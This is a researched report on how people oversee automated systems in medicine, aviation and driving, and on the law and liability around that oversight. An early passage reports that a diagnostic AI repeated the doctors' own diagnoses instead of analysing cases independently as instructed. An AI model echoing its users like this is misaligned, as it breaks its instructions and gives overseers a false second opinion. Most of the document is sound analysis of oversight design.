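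The gap between the two orders was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so neither has a large overall advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The AI by itself averaged 87%, and neither group clearly did better or worse than that. (The paper's abstract gives 90%, which is apparently the median.)

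A design flaw may have held back the doctors who answered before the AI. The AI read their answers before giving its own and tended to repeat them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A hospital could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and showing its result only after the doctor has answered.

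The doctors who used the AI second spent 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. Without six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap was about 90 seconds. Both groups did much better than the doctors in Goh and Gallo's trial, who scored 76% with ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute this to their design, but their doctors were also more used to AI, and all of them gave it the whole case.

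Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial mostly measures how well doctors use good advice. The order should matter more when the advice is wrong, but there too the evidence is mixed. Pesapane's radiologists followed altered advice about as often whether they saw it before or after their own reading. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and final accuracy was similar in either order. But among the doctors who also got a written explanation, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's prediction first. Each doctor met only two or three wrong predictions, so one lucky answer could take a doctor out of that category.

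Advice may also help more when it comes early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if given before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Doctors who have committed to an answer are less easily swayed by advice, whether it is right or wrong.

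### Making people stop and think

Asking for the doctor's answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting advice from a simulated AI. They asked about 200 people online to swap an ingredient in a meal for one with fewer carbohydrates. Some people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation.

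Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the help least. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. The bias was again worst among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

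Doctors who dislike an extra step can't skip it in an hour-long experiment, but on a ward they can do it carelessly for years. Outcome data on surgical checklists show the risk. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist that makes the team pause and confirm key facts aloud. When Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths hardly changed (0.71% before and 0.65% after). Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements may explain some of the first result. Another plausible reason for the difference is that some Ontario teams filled in the form without having the conversation.

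### Signals that the advice is doubtful

A hospital can mark the advice that most needs checking instead of slowing down every decision. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. All 72 doctors had some training in AI. Each judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

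Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, to set their expectations, and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points in Qazi's earlier trial, so the signals may recover a useful part of that loss. It is unclear from the overall score whether they made doctors reject bad advice or trust good advice more. The effects of the general reminder and the traffic light also can't be separated, since the same doctors got both.

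The trial's mix of cases favoured the traffic light, because warnings are more often false when real problems are rare. If the light shows red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, 89% of red lights are justified when half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, but only 30% when 5% are wrong. Doctors would soon notice, and might start to ignore the red light as they do other alarms that are often false.

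Planted errors are also easier for other models to find than natural ones, because the researchers wrote them and the three raters were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT misses a rare disease on its own, models trained on similar text may miss it too, and the doctor then sees a green light beside a wrong answer. None of the models has examined the patient, so a green light is no reason to dismiss a nurse's worry.

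### When explanations mislead

Many designers hoped that people would catch a machine's mistakes if they could see its reasons. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues tested this with 623 members of the public as well as the doctors. Each member of the public judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

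| What accompanied the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heatmap of the areas that mattered | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations were the most persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong. They still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the prediction alone) because the AI was usually right. If people kept responding the same way, written explanations would do more harm than good only when the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. That calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although patients would not see them that way.

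The doctors had the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right for only 11.5% of the images. The bare prediction raised that by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which supports that view. But the doctors were right about only one image in nine without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. The result is therefore weak evidence that they would resist wrong advice on conditions they normally recognise. The written explanations helped in another way, as doctors who read them were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

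Spitzer and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a study of 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. A list of five possible diagnoses barely helped. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer between 63% and 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those shown step-by-step reasoning. A list may look complete, so radiologists don't consider diagnoses that aren't on it.

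Better advice explains some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this, but not when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often without the reasoning as with it, so the experiment does not show that reasoning helps people catch errors.

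*AI Watchdog* summarises five older studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. A paragraph on why a mole's border looks irregular is no easier to check than the mole itself. But an explanation that points to something a clinician can verify in seconds, such as a swollen calf or crackles at the base of one lung, prompts them to examine the patient. This is an inference from laboratory tasks, and the radiologists and dermatology participants had no patient to examine.

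### Letting the software decide some cases alone

All these remedies keep a person involved in every case. But as described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most X-rays should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to both. Google DeepMind (2023) announced CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a method for dividing cases in this way.

1. Developers collect past cases for which they have the AI's confidence score, the doctors' decision and the true diagnosis. CoDoC does not need the images.
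2. CoDoC compares how often the AI and the doctors were right at each level of the AI's score.
3. From this it learns the ranges of scores in which the AI did better.
4. When a new patient's score falls in one of those ranges, the AI's answer stands. Otherwise the doctors read the case in the usual way.

An invented set of 1,000 past cases shows why this can beat both the AI and the doctors.

| AI's score for disease | Cases | AI right | Doctors right | Who decides in future |
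|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 588 | 570 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 300 | 210 | 255 | Doctors |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 92 | 85 | AI |

The AI alone is right 890 times and the doctors alone 910 times. If the AI and the doctors each decide the cases they are better at, together they are right 935 times, and the doctors read only 300 cases. In terms of the override formula, doctors can neither overturn the AI's correct answers nor correct its errors in the ranges where it decides.

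*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) reports that, on past mammograms from British screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. The researchers calculated these figures from records, using the AI systems of that time, so CoDoC did not affect any woman's care.

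A later study tried a simpler division of work in live screening. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that software excluded the mammograms it rated as low risk, and radiologists read only about a third of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much, so more healthy women had an anxious wait for further tests. The CoDoC calculation had pointed to fewer false alarms. The systems and populations differed, but results from old records do not always carry over to a working clinic.

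The thresholds go out of date if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, so someone has to keep checking a sample of the cases that the software decides. The radiologists' accuracy may also change, because they would now read only the difficult third of mammograms, with a far higher proportion of cancers and few plainly normal breasts. CoDoC's estimate of their accuracy comes from when they read every mammogram.

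### Flying by hand to stay in practice

Airlines have the longest experience of asking people to do by hand what a machine could do. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to build manual flying into ordinary flights as well as training. Its 2022 guidance, Advisory Circular 120-123, went further. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. In a non-binding 2025 bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, it notes that the American guidance allows extensive manual flight in normal operations, and asks airlines to assess carefully when this is suitable.

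European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever they can. Pilots flying by hand have less attention for the radio and other aircraft, and the autopilot is mandatory in some airspace because aircraft fly so close together there. EASA therefore advises airlines to choose carefully the phases of flight, weather and traffic in which pilots fly by hand, and to use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying leads to larger deviations.

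The evidence for manual-flying policies is indirect. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, list simulator studies, including Haslbeck and Hoermann's, that link recent flying with more precise manual control. These studies compared pilots who already flew different amounts, and none randomly assigned airlines to adopt a manual-flying policy. They measured precision, not accidents. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so nobody could have tested whether its 2013 advice had worked.

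Manual flying may also exercise the wrong skills. The pilots in Casner's study had kept most of their control skills but had more trouble navigating and recognising failed instruments. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but follows the map display and the steering bars gets very little practice at either.

Simulators can give pilots those harder tasks with no risk to passengers. In a 2013 study by Casner and two colleagues, eighteen Boeing 747 pilots responded well to stalls, wind shear and engine failures in the form they knew from training. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and much more varied. Airlines can make simulator exercises less predictable at little cost. Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* proposes a programme, still untested, that combines simulator exercises with manual flying on ordinary flights.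 Simulators are limited in teaching bodily sensation because they have no room to keep accelerating, so they imitate long accelerations by tilting the cabin.

Nuclear power has stricter rules than aviation. According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. All operators also take a yearly operating test. Gan and Gan suggest adapting these rules for anyone who checks a machine's work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking and regular unaided tests on cases with planted errors.

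They also show why an organisation can't wait for the machine to fail before retraining its staff. If staff lose 10% of a skill each month and retraining takes four months to have an effect, a team that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start at about 1.37, because 1.37 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1. These figures are illustrative, and real rates of loss would have to come from repeated tests.

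### AI-free sessions in hospitals

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. A common proposal is for doctors to do some of their work with the AI switched off, as pilots disconnect the autopilot. The proposal rests on an analogy with aviation, and the closest medical data are discouraging. The Polish endoscopists in Budzyń's study did almost half of their later colonoscopies without the software, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. If the cause was a loss of skill or a change of habit, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

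AI-free sessions also pose a risk to patients that manual flying in clear weather does not pose to passengers. If detection software adds three percentage points to a doctor's adenoma detection rate, then for every 100 patients examined without it, about three will go home with a growth that the doctor would otherwise have found. Hospitals can reduce this risk by having doctors practise on recorded videos with known polyps. This can preserve the ability to recognise a polyp, but not the manual skill of flattening a fold to reveal one.

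Doctors assessing scans or written cases can practise unaided by answering before they see the AI's answer, so nobody has to go without AI. Everett's trial suggests that this adds about a minute per case. The AI's answer also gives doctors quick feedback on every case, which Kahneman and Klein thought essential for reliable intuition, although the feedback is only as good as the AI. No trial described here has followed doctors long enough to see whether answering first preserves their skill.

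### Watching the driver

A driver cannot give an answer before the car acts, so car makers try to keep the driver's attention on the road. A camera behind the wheel tracks the driver's eyes or head, and the car warns a driver who looks away for too long. If the driver ignores the warnings, many systems slow the car or switch themselves off.

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues tested how well attention alone prevents crashes in a car that steers itself very reliably but needs supervision. On a test track, 76 people drove such a car for about half an hour before it approached a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its lane and did not avoid it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

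There is good evidence that driver monitoring changes where drivers look, but much weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. It should still help drivers like those in NHTSA's Tesla investigation who apparently never saw a hazard that was visible for five seconds or more. It does less for a Ford driver who watches a stopped car ahead and assumes that the cruise control has detected it. Drivers might learn not to assume this by experiencing a failure on a test track or in a simulator, as pilots now do with stalls. Frequent warnings also give drivers who are already watching the road a reason to look for ways round the system.

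### What extra checking costs

Making people more sceptical of a machine's errors can also make them more sceptical of its correct answers. Everett and colleagues found that after doctors consulted the AI as a second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Suppose a machine is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, and the person supervising it corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. A new design makes the person more critical, so they correct 60% of the errors but wrongly override 6% of the correct answers. They now correct 50 more errors but override 95 more correct answers, which leaves 45 more cases wrong. If the design adds a minute per case, it also takes about 170 more hours.

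The outcome changes if the extra checking falls where errors are likely. Suppose a warning signal flags 1,000 of the cases, which contain half of the machine's 500 errors. If the person becomes more critical of only those cases, to the same degree as before, they correct 25 more errors and make seven or eight more correct answers wrong, for about 17 hours' work. They catch no more of the other 250 errors, which carry no warning.

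## How do law and liability shape the human's part?

Extra checking takes time, and the law affects how much checking hospitals, airlines and car makers pay for. Some rules require a person to supervise the machine, and others determine who is legally responsible for harm when the machine or its supervisor fails.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that triages emergency patients. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it in any situation and stop it safely.

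Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Awareness may not be enough to prevent errors, since the doctors in Qazi's study followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training. The article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It specifies no minimum time per case or amount of unaided practice, whereas American reactor operators must work a set number of shifts to stay qualified.

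None of these duties applies yet. An EU regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emergency triage, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

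A company that sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore install a system in 2029 that was never subject to Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The same regulation softened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

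### Why most transport falls outside these duties

An annex to the Act lists related product laws in two sections. Products under Section A, including medical devices, come under the high-risk duties. Section B covers cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways, and the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to them directly.

The Act's final provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, amend the transport laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The amended aviation law refers to the part of the Act that contains Article 14 but not the part that contains Article 26. An airline's duty to use competent pilots comes from aviation's own licensing and training rules, which are much more detailed.

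Medical devices nearly moved to Section B too. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would have left very few of the Act's provisions applying to them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The campaign group Health Action International objected to a similar plan in the European Parliament, warning in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations.

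The final regulation moved only machinery. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the dispute will continue in a separate revision of medical device law. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own laws give equivalent protection, and it must specify these limits by August 2027. Article 26 is not one of those requirements, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people.

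### Can the clinician check the reasoning?

In American law, whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check it. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The software must not analyse medical images or signals, so programs that read mammograms or ECGs remain devices. It must work from the kind of medical information found in a patient's record and support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

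To meet this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. The agency does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts one within 24 hours is not.

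A right to check means little without time to use it. The FDA's guidance addresses this problem, which Article 14 leaves open. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

The condition also depends on the developer's intent, so software can meet it even if few clinicians ever review its reasoning. Most users of the sepsis system TREWS did not understand its score. In Xu's experiments, written explanations made both right and wrong predictions more persuasive.

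### Safeguard or formality

Oversight duties can prevent some serious failures. Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that the MCAS software existed. A rule that supervisors must understand a system's capacities and limits would have made failing to tell them unlawful. A duty to give overseers authority also protects a nurse who departs from a score when her manager would prefer that she follow it.

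However, an organisation can satisfy the wording of an oversight requirement without anyone checking anything. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The Estonian laboratory staff whom van Voorst observed could have produced such a chart, even though none of them could tell whether the AI was right.

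Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that people often cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He proposed oversight by institutions instead, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An agency would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and submit it to democratic review. Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms, but a hospital could test its doctors and software together before relying on them.

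The disagreement depends partly on whether a regulator can measure oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Inspectors can check from documents whether staff have information and the authority to override. They would have to watch staff work, or give them cases with known errors, to learn whether they also have the time and skill. Airport security already uses a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

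### The moral crumple zone

If oversight exists only on paper, the overseer may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

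One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the plant's equipment signalled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, which damaged the reactor's core. Their decision made the accident worse, but the panel had misled them. Elish also discusses Air France 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly with confusing information.

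Under this idea, the nearest person can still be at fault. An investigator applying it has to ask what that person could have known and done in the time available, and compare that with the share of blame they received.

### Who paid for the crash in Tempe

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 while its safety operator was looking at her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

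A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced criminal charges.

The criminal case looks like a moral crumple zone, because only the person in the driving seat was prosecuted, although Uber had barely checked whether its operators were watching. But Vasquez had more control than Elish's term suggests. Although the car's alert came too late for anyone to react, she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road, which was her job.

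Outside the criminal case, Uber paid compensation, and the NTSB listed the company's weak safety practices among the causes. Operators tend to be easier to hold criminally responsible than companies because a prosecutor can point to one person's conduct in the seconds before a death, while many employees make a company's decisions over months.

Prosecutors can charge managers, however. After the Überlingen collision in 2002, a bereaved father killed the air traffic controller on duty. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. On the night of the collision, the controller had been handling the traffic alone while engineers had taken some of his equipment out of service.

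Civil juries can divide responsibility more precisely. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 Tesla crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and driven through a junction, killing a 22-year-old woman and injuring her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

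### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the approved system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding. A company approved by the regulator takes responsibility for the driving.

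The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and must keep the car insured and roadworthy. If the car cannot continue by itself, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the person a set period to take over. The immunity ends when that period runs out.

The length of the period will therefore matter a lot. Merat's simulator drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after a takeover. If a car gave ten seconds, its user could become liable while still working out what was happening, which would recreate Elish's problem. Under a 2018 law, victims already don't have to establish who was liable before they are compensated. If a self-driving car causes a crash, its insurer pays and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

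The Act does not protect drivers who supervise partial automation such as Ford's BlueCruise, and they remain responsible throughout. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested this arrangement.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Medicine has no equivalent of the user-in-charge. A doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice answers for the decision under ordinary malpractice law, so jurors' views of the AI's role matter.

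In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that an AI had also missed the problem, or that it had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed.

| What the participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
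|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Overruling an AI that turned out to be right raised the radiologist's chance of losing by about 30% in the first case and 20% in the second. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave no clear protection. With only about 130 people in each group, the six-point difference for the brain bleed could easily be due to chance.

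These results give a radiologist a legal reason to accept the software's marks even when she thinks they are false. If she dismisses a mark and is wrong, the record will show that the software had flagged the problem. If she accepts a false one, the patient has an unnecessary test, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. In the PRAIM screening study, radiologists dismissed more than half of the software's "safety net" alerts, and fear of a lawsuit could lead such doctors to recall more patients. The results give her no similar reason to be less careful when the software finds nothing, which may help to counter the errors of omission in Taib's experiment.

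An earlier experiment was more reassuring. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who chose a dose of a cancer drug after receiving an AI's advice, and whose patient was then harmed. Participants blamed doctors less for following advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not protect doctors in the same way. Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to make doctors ignore AI unless it confirmed standard practice, but participants did not clearly punish doctors for following advice to depart from it.

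How the radiologist used the AI also seems to matter. In a follow-up published in 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues presented participants with a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with about 53% if the radiologist had read it before and after seeing the result. Jurors therefore appear more lenient when the doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Everett's trial found no clear difference in accuracy between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the AI's result first, so the legal advantage may come more from care that jurors can see than from better decisions.

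In all these studies, people judged short written accounts on their own. Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Doctors' behaviour may depend less on actual verdicts than on what they fear a jury would do.

The 2025 experiment also suggests a way to reduce the pressure to accept every mark the AI makes. Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital that records this rate for its own software could use it to show a jury why a careful doctor might dismiss a mark.
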